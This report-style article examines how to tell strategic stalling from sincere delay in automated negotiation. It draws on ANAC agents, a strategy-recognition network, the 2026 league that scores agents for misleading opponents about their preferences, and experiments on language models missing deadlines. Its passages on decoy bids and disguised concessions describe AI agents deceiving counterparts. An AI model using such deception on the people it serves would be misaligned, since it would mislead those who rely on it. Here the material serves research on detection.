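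The unique bid index also needs long sessions. With only 100 offers, the fourth comparison has about six bids on each side, and the fifth has about three. A Boulware agent that changes its bid every round at that stage can produce a tie before its index reaches 5. ChargingBoul would then classify it as a Conceder, because its offers improve. This was less of a problem in the 2022 rerun, because ChargingBoul's sessions averaged 4,286 offers.

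ChargingBoul came second in the official contest with an average utility of 0.7238, just behind DreamTeam109Agent with 0.7247. After one team fixed a faulty agent, Renting reran the tournament, and ChargingBoul came first with 0.739. It reached agreement in 89% of its sessions.

ChargingBoul's classification of opponents may have had little to do with its success. In another tournament, Renting erased every agent's saved data after each session, so ChargingBoul had to use its default curve against everyone. It still came first. Its rivals lost their saved data too, which muddies the comparison, and DreamTeam109Agent fell from third place to seventeenth. But the result shows that a good fixed curve was enough to win. ChargingBoul's results also depend on which agents it faces. When the designers of a learning agent called ANOTO tested it against other opponents, it came tenth with an average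 utility of 0.62.

AgentFO2, another 2022 entry, counted how many issues changed between consecutive offers to distinguish opponents that concede over time from those that bid at random. Tjaronchery10Agent, also from 2022, refused to concede in its first few sessions with an opponent and softened slightly if this had not worked after three. It would have looked like a Hardliner in the log of its first session alone.

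### A neural network that recognises strategies

Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, describe a program that classifies opponents more specifically than ChargingBoul does with its three labels. It tries to identify the exact strategy an opponent is using, out of ten it has encountered before. Eight of these came from finalists in the 2014 to 2017 competitions, and the other two from a standard Boulware agent and an agent that makes random offers.

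To produce training data, they had each strategy negotiate with a fixed agent that mostly copies its opponent's concessions. They chose this agent because one that conceded easily would end the talks too soon, while a very tough one might drive the opponent away. They used four scenarios from the 2015 competition and simulated 50 negotiations for each combination of strategy and preferences, each with a deadline of 100 rounds. They trained the program on 80% of the negotiations and tested it on the rest.

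For each round, the program receives the utility of both sides' offers, the change since the previous round and the type of step, using the classification by Hindriks and colleagues with a tolerance of 0.002. It doesn't receive the bids themselves, since a bid about a used car means nothing in a negotiation about a university. When the opponent's preferences are unknown, the program estimates them from how often the opponent asks for each option. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, condenses these figures into 64 features. The program combines them with totals for the whole negotiation, including the number of silent steps, and gives each of the ten strategies a probability.

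The table shows how often the program identified the right strategy when it had trained on the same scenario and the opponent's preferences came from a known set. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Scenario | Possible deals | After 20 rounds | After 60 rounds | After 80 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Robbery | 18 | 27% | 43% | 51% | 81% |
| Car Profile | 240 | 35% | 61% | 70% | 93% |
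| Tram | 972 | 40% | 71% | 73% | 99% |
| University | 11,250 | 54% | 71% | 73% | 94% |
| Average | | 39% | 62% | 67% | 92% |

Accuracy rises by only five percentage points between rounds 60 and 80, then by 25 in the last twenty rounds. Li and colleagues attribute this to the finalists' tough style, which makes their last few bids the most revealing. Identifying the strategy this late is useful if the two agents will meet again, but not for a buyer who must decide in round 80 whether to keep talking.

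The program did worst in Bank Robbery, a scenario with only 18 possible deals. Li and colleagues explain that when most offers have to be repeats, even an agent that concedes steadily is hard to distinguish from a stubborn one. Strategies were easier to recognise when the two sides' preferences conflicted more, probably because agents with similar preferences have little reason to show their tactics.

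Accuracy also depends heavily on how closely the test resembles the training data. When the opponent's preferences were new to the program, it was right in 34% to 89% of cases after 100 rounds and in 19% to 61% after 60. When the scenario was new, it was right in 40% to 72% of cases after 100 rounds and in 22% to 58% after 60. Since the program recognises the same ten agents much less reliably in a new setting, it is unlikely to do better with agents that were not in its training data.

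### Why such a classifier cannot identify an unseen staller

The ten probabilities add up to 100%, so if the opponent is a staller that was not among the ten, the program still divides the full 100% among strategies the opponent is not using. The program gives each strategy a score, raises the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of that score, and divides each result by the sum of all ten. If Boulware scores 5 and the other nine score 0, Boulware gets 148/(148 + 9), or 94%. This means the opponent resembles a Boulware agent far more than it resembles the other nine. The chance that it is a Boulware agent may be lower than 94%, because the calculation leaves out every strategy that is not on the list.

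Adding "staller" as an eleventh strategy would help the program recognise only stallers like those in its training data. Other stallers might repeat one bid, switch between equivalent bids or follow a Boulware curve that stops just short of an acceptable price. More training data would not help when a staller and a sincere agent make identical offers, as the three laptop sellers did for 80 rounds.

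A program could instead flag any opponent that resembles none of the strategies it can recognise. This would catch some stallers, but it would also flag every sincere agent with a new design, and most entries in a yearly competition are new. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unseen strategies are a much harder problem. They suggest grouping strategies into broad types, or recognising a single characteristic, such as whether an agent is cooperative. The second idea would be more useful to an observer of a standoff, although a staller and a Hardliner would both look uncooperative.

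The program also assumes that the opponent uses one strategy throughout. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) warn in *The current state of automated negotiation theory* that an agent's strategy may change over time. A sincere agent that begins to stall halfway through would be an example. They also write that estimating an opponent's deadline can show whether stalling tactics would work. Unlike a strategy label, this estimate is evidence of what an agent could gain by delay.

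There appears to be no direct successor to this recogniser from 2025 or 2026. Work on language models has instead labelled what a negotiator does in each turn, without identifying the program behind it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) prompted a language model to discuss each turn as an economist, a statistician, a linguist and a cognitive scientist. It reduced the resulting 72 labels to 22 clusters by computer, then to 12 categories by hand. Such labels can describe a negotiator that nobody has seen before, but they don't show whether it would sign a deal.

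Li and colleagues expected agents to start concealing their strategies as programs got better at recognising them, and by 2026 a competition was rewarding agents for misleading their opponents.

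## The 2026 competition that rewarded misleading the opponent

In 2026, the Automated Negotiation League, ANAC's contest between negotiating programs, gave agents a reason to hide what they wanted. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), two agents negotiate a deal covering several issues by alternating offers, and either can walk away. Each knows its own utility function and reservation value but not its opponent's. Both know how many rounds they have, whereas the 2011 finalists negotiated against a clock. Agents meet the same opponents several times but may not save anything between negotiations, so they cannot build up profiles as ChargingBoul did in 2022.

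An agent's score is its advantage from the deal plus a share of one extra point for misleading its opponent. ANAC illustrates this with two people, Anna and Bart, dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas, while Bart likes bananas best and cherries least. If both are honest, they might agree that Anna takes the cherries, Bart takes the bananas and they split the apples. But if Anna already knows what Bart likes, she can pretend that bananas are her favourite too. She then presents giving up the bananas as a concession in return for all the cherries and apples, and Bart thinks he has done well.

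### How the league divides the extra point

Agent A's advantage is

adv = (*u*(deal) − *r*)/(max *u* − *r*),

where *u* is its utility function and *r* its reservation value. The laptop seller, with a reservation value of 0.25, would get (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.33 for a sale at $700. A failed negotiation has an advantage of zero.

For the extra point, each agent submits an estimate of its opponent's utility function, and the organisers compare it with the real one using Kendall rank correlation, *d*. This is the number of pairs of deals that the estimate puts in the right order, minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. (The league uses a version called tau-b, which also corrects for ties.) A perfect ranking gives a *d* of 1 and a reversed one gives −1. In the example of the three fruits, if Bart thinks Anna prefers bananas to cherries and cherries to apples,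 he is right about cherries and apples but wrong about the other two pairs, so *d* is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

The league rescales each correlation to an accuracy between 0 and 1, τ = (1 + *d*)/2, and splits the point in proportion. Agent A gets

τ(A)/(τ(A) + τ(B)),

where τ(A) is the accuracy of A's estimate of B. Suppose A's estimate has a correlation of 0.8 with B's real preferences, and B's estimate has a correlation of 0.2 with A's. These rescale to 0.9 and 0.6, so A gets 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 of the point and B gets 0.4.

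Each agent's share of the point depends only on the ratio of the two accuracies. An agent can therefore win most of the point without misleading anyone, and a high share may just mean that it reads its opponents well. If both agents start at 0.6, A can raise its share from 0.5 to 0.6 by improving its own accuracy to 0.9. If both start at 0.9, A can get the same increase by reducing B's accuracy to 0.6.

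In February, ANAC's *The 17th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (2026) called for agents that "negotiate and deceive", and in May ANAC (2026) changed this to "negotiate and conceal". The formula rewards deceiving more than concealing. If an agent reveals nothing, its opponent has to guess at random, with an expected correlation of about zero and an accuracy of 0.5. If the agent's own accuracy is 0.9, its share is then 0.64. If it instead misleads the opponent enough to lower the correlation to −0.6, the opponent's accuracy falls to 0.2 and the agent's share rises to 0.82.

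An agent with no opponent model gets none of the extra point. Under the 2026 rules, an unmodified MiCRO, which makes a new offer only when its opponent does, would therefore leave the whole point to any opponent with a usable estimate. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) cites a result by de Jonge that MiCRO beats the strongest ANAC agents without modelling its opponent, because the competition's classic scenarios are too simple for modelling to help in a one-to-one contest.

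### Whether stalling could pay

The score has no term for delay, so a deal in the last round counts as much as the same deal in the first. An agent also gains nothing from a breakdown. The formula still divides the extra point when talks fail, but any deal above the reservation value adds to the agent's score. A laptop seller with a share of 0.6 would score 0.6 without a sale and 0.93 with a sale at $700. Doing well in this league is therefore not evidence of stalling.

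An agent that learns faster than its opponent may be a small exception. Every further offer gives both agents more data, so the faster learner could gain by prolonging the talks even if the terms never improved. Suppose both accuracies are 0.7 after 20 rounds, and by round 80 the seller's has risen to 0.9 while the buyer's stays at 0.7. The seller's share would have grown from 0.5 to 0.56. Waiting for that gain would count as stalling as defined here, but the seller would still want to sign before the last round, because a decent deal is worth much more than 0.06.

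### What an agent reveals by conceding

The rule also gives a sincere agent a new reason to hold firm, since each new offer tells the opponent something about its preferences. MiCRO is an extreme case because it proposes deals in its own order of preference. Suppose there are 100 possible deals and the opponent ranks them in the order in which MiCRO first proposed them, guessing the order of the rest. After *k* different offers, the expected correlation is

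1 − (100 − *k*)(99 − *k*)/(100 × 99).

That value is 0.02 after one offer, 0.19 after ten and 0.75 after fifty. By this method, an opponent would learn almost nothing from a Hardliner, and very little from an agent that repeated its favourite deal until the last few rounds and then jumped to a compromise. A long run of identical offers could come from an agent that was hiding its preferences but intended to sign.

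Repeating one offer hides an agent's preferences less well when the opponent knows how the utility function is built. In ANAC's classic scenarios, each issue contributes separately to an agent's utility. Suppose the laptop seller negotiates over price (high or low) and delivery (slow or fast), cares more about price, and keeps asking for a high price with slow delivery. The buyer can infer the seller's preferred option on each issue and rank the four deals by how many of those options they contain. This ranking puts five of the six pairs of deals in the right order and ties the sixth, for a correlation of 0.91.

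Repeating a decoy works better. If the seller keeps asking for a high price with *fast* delivery, the same method gives the buyer a correlation of only 0.18. With the seller's own accuracy at 0.9, its share of the extra point rises from 0.48 to 0.60. If the buyer accepts the decoy, the seller loses whatever slow delivery was worth to it. But Kendall correlation depends only on the order of the deals, so the seller gains the same 0.12 whether slow delivery is worth 0.3 to it or 0.02. The seller therefore does best to lie about an issue that hardly matters to it.

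In both cases, the seller's repetition rate is the same as a Hardliner's, so counting repeats would not show whether the seller was hiding its preferences.

### Practice runs before the final

ANAC (2026) announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026. The organisers had earlier run practice tournaments so that teams could test their agents, and the rankings from these are not final standings. ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results* covers the largest practice tournament, in which 40 agents played 25,600 negotiations and individual scores ranged from 0 to 10,000. ChangAgent had the highest average score at 5,154, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 at 5,092 and Snake at 5,020.

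The top two scores are too close to show which agent was better. Each agent played 1,280 negotiations, and their scores had standard deviations of about 2,000, so the 62-point difference has a standard error of about 80. The field also changed before the final, and Snake is not among the 32 teams that ANAC (2026) listed for the official competition.

The practice scores combine the advantage with the share for misleading, so ChangAgent may have hidden its preferences well, read its opponents well or negotiated good deals. They also don't show whether it conceded late or repeated offers. Answering those questions would require its offer logs, code or designers' report. ANAC asked teams to explain in their reports how their bids misled opponents.

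ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) includes nine small, earlier practice runs from March to May that provide limited evidence about late concession. Standard Boulware, steady and Conceder agents played a default agent in every run and one other program in eight of them. The Boulware agent, which concedes late, outscored the Conceder in all nine runs and came first in three. But in every run, at least a quarter of its negotiations earned it zero, probably because the talks failed. Under the rules, an agent without an opponent model would get nothing from a failed negotiation.

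These runs are a poor guide to the final. The default agent came first in six of them and second in the other three, but then finished last of 40 in the large practice tournament, with an average of 1,245. Its success against a few standard programs evidently did not carry over to opponents that teams had designed for this league.

Late concession by a finalist would not have been a sign of deception either. *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) describes SAC Agent, a winner of the previous year's league. The agent conceded according to the time elapsed, and a reinforcement-learning model adjusted the rate. That league rewarded agents for combinations of deals made with several opponents in sequence, not for misleading them.

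### Mistaking a disguise for a refusal to concede

Hidden preferences distort any concession rate that an observer calculates from estimated utilities. Suppose Anna values cherries at 0.6, apples at 0.3 and bananas at 0.1, but has convinced Bart that she values bananas at 0.6, cherries at 0.3 and apples at 0.1. She opens by demanding all the fruit and then makes one concession. Bart's favourite deal would leave her with nothing, so her concession rate is the value of what she has offered to give up.

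| Fruit Anna offers to give up | Her real concession rate | The rate Bart calculates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Bananas | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Apples | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cherries | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If Anna offers the apples, she gives up almost a third of what the basket is worth to her, but Bart calculates a tenth and may conclude that she is refusing to concede. He overestimates her concession if she offers the bananas, which are worth very little to her. A staller could use this overestimate to appear cooperative, as long as its concessions still left the other side without an acceptable deal.

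The disguise can also change the apparent timing of concessions. Suppose Anna gives up the bananas in round 10 of 100 and the apples in round 95. Her real concession rate stays at 0.1 for most of the talks and then rises to 0.4, as a Boulware agent's might. Bart sees a rate of 0.6 from round 10 and 0.7 at the end, which looks like the pattern of an early Conceder. If she gives up the fruit in the reverse order, he sees hardly any concession until round 95, although she made three-quarters of her concessions in round 10. A program that recognises strategies from estimated utilities, such as the one by Li and colleagues, would start from the same wrong concession rates.

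Bart can avoid part of the problem by measuring what each offer is worth to him. He knows his own preferences, so Anna cannot distort that measure by lying about hers. If her offers keep getting better for him, the talks are moving towards a deal he could accept, whatever the offers are worth to her. If they don't, he still can't tell whether she is refusing to concede or giving up things he doesn't want.

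Researchers could measure these errors, because ANAC requires teams to submit their source code and adds it to the league's software for later use. According to ANAC's *ANL 2026 League Tutorial*, the software can export the full record of a negotiation and reports advantage and deception separately. They could give an agent known preferences and calculate its concession curve twice, once from its real utility function and once from its opponent's estimate of that function. The tutorial's example agent, BOANeg, would be a natural baseline because it concedes on a fixed schedule and estimates its opponent's preferences from the offers it receives, but does nothing to disguise its own. If the two curves differed much more for the league's entrants than for BOANeg, an observer would have reason to distrust concession rates calculated from estimated preferences.

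## Language models that miss deadlines because they have no clock

Agents in the 2026 league have a known number of rounds, but a language model negotiating against a real clock may not be able to tell how much time is left. It can therefore miss a deadline unintentionally, and an observer who saw only the failed negotiation might mistake this for strategic stalling.

### A job offer with a time limit

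In experiments that began in late 2025, pairs of language models negotiated a job offer, with one playing a human-resources manager and the other a candidate. They had to agree on seven issues, including salary, starting date and vacation, and each had a private table of points. A long vacation gave the candidate 4,000 points and reduced the manager's score by 1,200. An early starting date gave the manager 4,000 and took 1,200 from the candidate, so both could gain by trading one for the other. Either side could also end the talks and take an alternative worth 4,500 points, and nothing in the instructions rewarded delay.

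The models had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate a spoken conversation, the researchers deducted the time each message would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute, and told the models they were doing this. Messages from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest averaged 93 words, or 37 seconds of speech, so 240 seconds left room for about six of them. In one condition, the researchers told the models the time limit once, at the start. In the other, they also gave the models the number of seconds left at every turn. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each figure in the first three rows is based on 100 negotiations.

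| Time limit | Models hear the limit once | Models see the time left at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All 300 negotiations | 4% | 32% |

The countdown made the models much more likely to accept offers. The researchers fitted a regression to 4,195 offers, controlling for the time limit and each offer's value to the recipient. Seeing the time left multiplied the odds of acceptance by 6.38, which would raise a 1% chance to about 6%. An extra 1,000 points for the recipient doubled the odds, so the countdown had about the same effect as improving the offer by 2,650 points.

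The countdown hardly changed the combined value of the last offer to the two sides, which averaged 19,476 points without it and 19,454 with it, out of a possible 23,800. These totals don't measure concessions, because a higher salary moves points from the manager to the candidate without changing the sum. But they do show that most of these talks failed with valuable offers available, since the two sides' alternatives were worth only 9,000 points together.

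### The same model under a turn limit

When the researchers limited the number of messages instead of the time, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations at each limit from five to nine total messages. Only five of these 500 negotiations failed, and in each of them one side left to take its alternative before the turns ran out.

Under the time limits without the countdown, the model exchanged an average of 6.7 messages and closed 4% of its deals. Under a turn limit, five messages were enough to close 99%, so a shortage of messages cannot explain most of its failures. The researchers do not treat the two kinds of limit as equivalent, because a turn limit removes the need to estimate time and lets the model write longer messages without using up more of the limit.

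Newer models do about as well under turn limits. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models each negotiated a price with a simulated counterpart over a limited number of rounds. When a mutually beneficial price existed, twelve of them reached a deal in 95.1% to 99.9% of cases, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so in 52.2%. The models almost never agreed to a deal when no such price existed, so they weren't just accepting everything. However, the counterpart made deals fairly easy to reach, since even a simple program that gave up only 1% of its remaining range with each offer reached a deal in 92.2% of cases.

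### What the countdown supplies

A language model does no computation while it waits for a message. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) explains that it can only infer afterwards how long it waited, from timestamps or the amount of text. While it writes, it could estimate the elapsed time from the length of its output if it knew its speed. In the paper's test, six models saw only the text of two responses and judged which had taken longer to generate. They were right 67% to 92% of the time. Length is a worse guide to the other side's delay, since a short message may follow a long pause.

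The negotiating models could have estimated much of the elapsed time, because they knew the speaking rate and could see the conversation. Later experiments tested whether they had forgotten the limit or had failed to do the calculation. In one condition, the researchers reminded the models of the total time limit at every turn but did not give the time left. In another, they instructed the models to count the words so far, convert them to seconds and subtract the result from the limit. Each figure below covers 300 negotiations.

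| Model | Added condition | Limit heard once | With the added condition | Time left visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Reminder of total limit | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Reminder of total limit | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | Reminder of total limit | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | Instructed time tracking | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Instructed time tracking | 2% | 36% | 24% |
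| GPT-5-mini | Instructed time tracking | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Reminding the models of the time limit helped two of them slightly and the third not at all, so forgetting the limit explains little of the problem. Telling GPT-5.1-chat-latest to track the time helped it even more than the countdown did. That model could evidently work out the time but didn't do so unless told to.

The same instruction hurt GPT-5-mini's performance. When the researchers removed the speaking delay, the model closed 95% to 98% of its deals with no help, but only 21% to 60% when told to track the time. An observer therefore can't replace a visible clock with an instruction to keep track of time.

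*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimate how long their own tasks will take by a factor of four to seven. A negotiator with that bias would expect to run out of time sooner than it actually would, which would give it reason to settle early. The missed deadlines therefore seem more likely to come from not estimating time at all than from estimating it badly.

The lack of a countdown explains only part of the missed deadlines. In another condition, the models saw no countdown, but every turn included a line saying that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with this line than with the countdown, although the line did not give the time left. This result rules out a general inability to respond to deadlines, but the model also seems to have had difficulty turning a falling number of seconds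 into a decision to settle.

The urgency line would be a poor test for stalling because it is partly an instruction to settle. An agent that closes a deal after reading it may have learned that time was short, or may just have followed the instruction. A plain countdown shows the time left and leaves the agent to decide whether to settle.

The countdown's effect did not depend on the simulated speaking delay. Without the delay, the countdown still raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's closure rate from 1% to 84% under a 30-second limit and from 83% to 96% under a 60-second limit. With two minutes or more, the model closed practically every deal with or without the countdown.

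### Models that fail with the clock in view

The researchers repeated the main experiment with other models and settings. In the table, "reasoning" means the model writes out private working before it replies. The last two columns are for the negotiations without a countdown.

| Model | Deals, limit heard once | Deals, time left visible | Messages per negotiation | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
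| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 | 106 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 | 93 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 | 141 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2.9 | 208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% | 3.3 | 153 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0% | 1.3% | 3.2 | 142 |
| Qwen3-8b, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 | 48 |
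| Qwen3-8b, reasoning | 0% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 49 |

The countdown never lowered the closure rate, but only five of the ten differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning failed to close a deal in all 600 of its negotiations, half of which showed the countdown. An observer who treated failure despite a visible countdown as proof of stalling would have concluded that the model was stalling, although it had the same instructions as the other models and nothing to gain from delay.

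The researchers suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a weak negotiator in this setting, but its long messages may matter at least as much. Each message averaged 208 words and took 83 seconds to say, so a 240-second negotiation had room for only three. GPT-5.1 had the same problem. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8b used up their time on private reasoning before they spoke, with roughly 1,800 and 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) per message. A countdown can't help an agent much if it gets only two or three turns.

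Qwen3-8b without reasoning had plenty of turns and still closed the same share of deals with the countdown as without it. It may have ignored the countdown. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether models can tell when an earlier answer may be out of date and needs to be looked up again. Without timestamps, the models matched people's preferences about as often as random guessing would, which scores 50%. With a timestamp on every message, none reached 65%. An agent can therefore be shown the time and still make little use of it.

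The task can also be too hard for the time available. In a second scenario, a start-up and an animator had to agree on eight issues. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no deals without the countdown. With the countdown, it still closed none within 300 seconds and only 3% to 5% within 360 to 480 seconds.

### Newer agents that can check the time

By late 2026, some agents could keep to a schedule well. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents a clock and asked them to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and its GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%, mostly because it worked for about as long as the task needed instead of the time requested. The tasks were not negotiations, but the results show that an observer can't assume a current model is good or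 bad at keeping time.

A model with access to a clock may also fail to check it in time. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one question, Fable 5.1 thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after fifteen. A four-minute negotiation would have ended before that first check. The agents also relied on timestamps and similar evidence to estimate how long a finished run had taken. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed this evidence from the records, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38.

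Better timekeeping also gives a stalling agent more control. In 14 of 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent appeared to finish its task and then slept until the requested time was up. It was following an instruction to work for the full period, so this is not evidence of bad faith. But an agent that can wait out a set period could also do so to use up a counterpart's time.

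The software around an agent determines what it can see. negmas-llm, a package for running negotiations between language models, sends the model the step number and timing information every round. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a model that processes input and output in 200-millisecond slices and is meant to have a direct sense of elapsed time. If an agent in either system misses a deadline, not knowing the time is a much less plausible explanation.

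### Comparing behaviour with and without a clock

An agent's behaviour near a deadline is only informative if the agent knows when the deadline is. A Boulware agent that misjudges the time can look like a Hardliner, as the laptop seller did when it misjudged the buyer's deadline.

An observer who suspects an agent of stalling should therefore compare its behavior with and without a visible clock before judging its intent. Both sets of negotiations should take place in the same period, because the model behind a name can change. With the countdown, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached deals in 32% of negotiations in the main experiment, but in only 23% and 24% in the later ones. The observer should also change only whether the suspected agent sees the clock, and keep the other side's view the same. In the experiments, both sides saw the countdown, so either could have been responsible for the extra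 deals.

As with the acceptance rules tested on the 2010 agents, a failed negotiation is stronger evidence of stalling when sincere agents rarely fail. Suppose that one agent in ten is a staller that never signs, and that negotiations with the other nine fail as often as those between copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest did.

| Condition | Negotiations that fail with a sincere agent | Probability that an agent is stalling after one failure |
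|---|---|---|
| Time limit heard once | 96% | 10% |
| Time left visible at every turn | 68% | 14% |
| Limit of five to nine messages | 1% | 92% |

Missing a deadline is only weak evidence of stalling even when the agent has a clock, and almost no evidence without one. For this model, a turn limit is a far better test because sincere agents almost always close a deal within it. The 92% figure would be much too high for a market of weaker negotiators, so before relying on a turn limit, the observer should check that agents known to be sincere close deals within it.

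Success with a visible clock is more informative than failure. If an agent closes few deals when it is told the time limit only once, but many when it can see the time, it was probably not trying to avoid a deal. But it could still have gained from delay. A buyer that profits from paying late might use the countdown to wait until the last few seconds before signing, and it would pass this test as easily as a sincere buyer.

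## Language models and the price of delay in supply contracts

An agent that can see the clock may still have no reason to hurry. An experimenter can give it one by reducing the value of a deal with each round of delay. An agent that wants a contract should then settle sooner, while one that never intends to sign loses no contract value by waiting.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts with each other 9,840 times, in most cases with a stated cost of delay. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether its customers will want about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers, each of which counts as a round, and both get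 nothing if ten rounds pass without a contract. By the paper's formulas, the best contract creates a combined expected profit of about $2,160 if demand is high and $960 if it is low.

Each agent's prompt included both sides' discount factors. A contract signed in round three keeps 81% of its value for an agent with a factor of 0.9, but only 16% for one with a factor of 0.4. No agent could gain from delay itself or from a failed negotiation, so the records show how long agents take when they have no motive to stall.

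### Why theory predicts agreement within two rounds

Liang and Xu compared the models with an equilibrium from *Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information* (Feng, Lai and Lu, 2015). In that equilibrium, the seller revises its beliefs about demand after each of the buyer's moves.

Suppose first that both sides know the demand. The talks then follow Rubinstein's model and end with the first offer. *GLEE* (2024), a set of economic games for testing language models, gives the opening side's share when the two discount factors may differ:

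(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ the other side's. With both factors at 0.9, this gives the same 53% as before, but a buyer that opens gets only 16% if its own factor is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9.

Private information complicates this, because a buyer with high demand might pretend that its demand is low in order to pay less. With both factors at 0.9, the buyer would earn about $1,137 from its own contract for 80 units, but only about $745 from the low-demand buyer's contract for 40, so it has no reason to pretend. If the buyer's factor is 0.4, it would earn only $338 from its own contract and $389 from the other, so it would gain by pretending. A buyer whose demand really is low then has to order slightly fewer than 40 units, so that a high-demand buyer wouldn't gain by copying it. In both cases the seller can infer the demand from the order and accepts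 in round one.

If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts the first offer. A low-demand buyer refuses it and makes a counteroffer in round two, which the seller accepts. The refusal is a signal, as in the reputation models described earlier, but it takes only one round. The two kinds of buyer are equally common, so negotiations opened by the seller average 1.5 rounds. Those opened by the buyer average one round. Each side opens half the time, so the overall average is (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25 rounds.

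The prediction is 1.25 rounds at every combination of discount factors in the experiment. In equilibrium, impatience worsens an agent's terms but does not speed up agreement. Feng and colleagues analysed only the case in which the seller opens. Liang and Xu worked out the other case themselves and proved that immediate agreement is an equilibrium, but they did not prove that it is the only one, so the 1.25 figure is less certain than it looks.

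### Longer talks that nearly always ended in a contract

In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model faced a copy of itself. The negotiations took an average of 2.98 rounds, and 98.9% of them ended in agreement. Liang and Xu sorted the models into three tiers by capability. The table gives the share of the highest possible joint profit that each tier captured, before and after the discount for delay.

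| Tier | Agreement | Mean rounds | Profit captured | Profit captured after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

The strongest models wrote the best contracts but took the longest, and discounting for the delay eliminated their advantage. The clearest case is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which captured 98.7% of the possible profit before discounting but only 50.8% after, because it took 3.75 rounds.

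The tiers are only a rough guide to speed. Among OpenAI's models, the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, was the slowest at 3.40 rounds, while GPT-5.2 took 2.68. GPT-4o-mini also accounts for about 22 of the 24 negotiations that ran out of rounds. These failures look like poor bargaining rather than an attempt to avoid a deal, since 36% of the contracts it signed with a copy of itself lost money for one side.

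Human bargaining has a similar pattern of delay without breakdown. *Private Information and Dynamic Bargaining in Supply Chains* (Davis and Hyndman, 2021) reports an experiment in which people negotiated supply contracts and the supplier's costs were sometimes private. Keeping the costs private made the talks longer but no more likely to fail.

### What the models did with the extra rounds

Liang and Xu attribute much of the delay to search. Sellers that made the first offer proposed an average of 60.5 units, close to the midpoint between 80 and 40, rather than an offer that would separate high-demand buyers from low-demand ones. A contract for 60 units wastes about $366 of the possible profit with either kind of buyer. With both discount factors at 0.9, waiting one round costs the two sides less, about $216 in total if demand is high and $96 if it is low. A buyer that rejects such an offer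 in order to correct the quantity is therefore acting sensibly, even though the talks then last longer than predicted in equilibrium.

Buyers that opened the negotiation did better. They asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, and the final quantities stayed close to these. Yet their negotiations took 2.97 rounds, almost the same as the 2.99 when sellers opened. Liang and Xu conclude from the transcripts that these agents spent the remaining rounds haggling over price after the quantity was mostly settled.

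They also suggest that capable models use extra rounds to find better contracts. Their own test of reasoning effort casts some doubt on this. When they let GPT-5.2 reason more before each move, the average number of rounds fell from 2.95 to 2.53, while the profit captured before discounting stayed between 97% and 98%. A model can apparently do some of this searching in its reasoning rather than in extra rounds.

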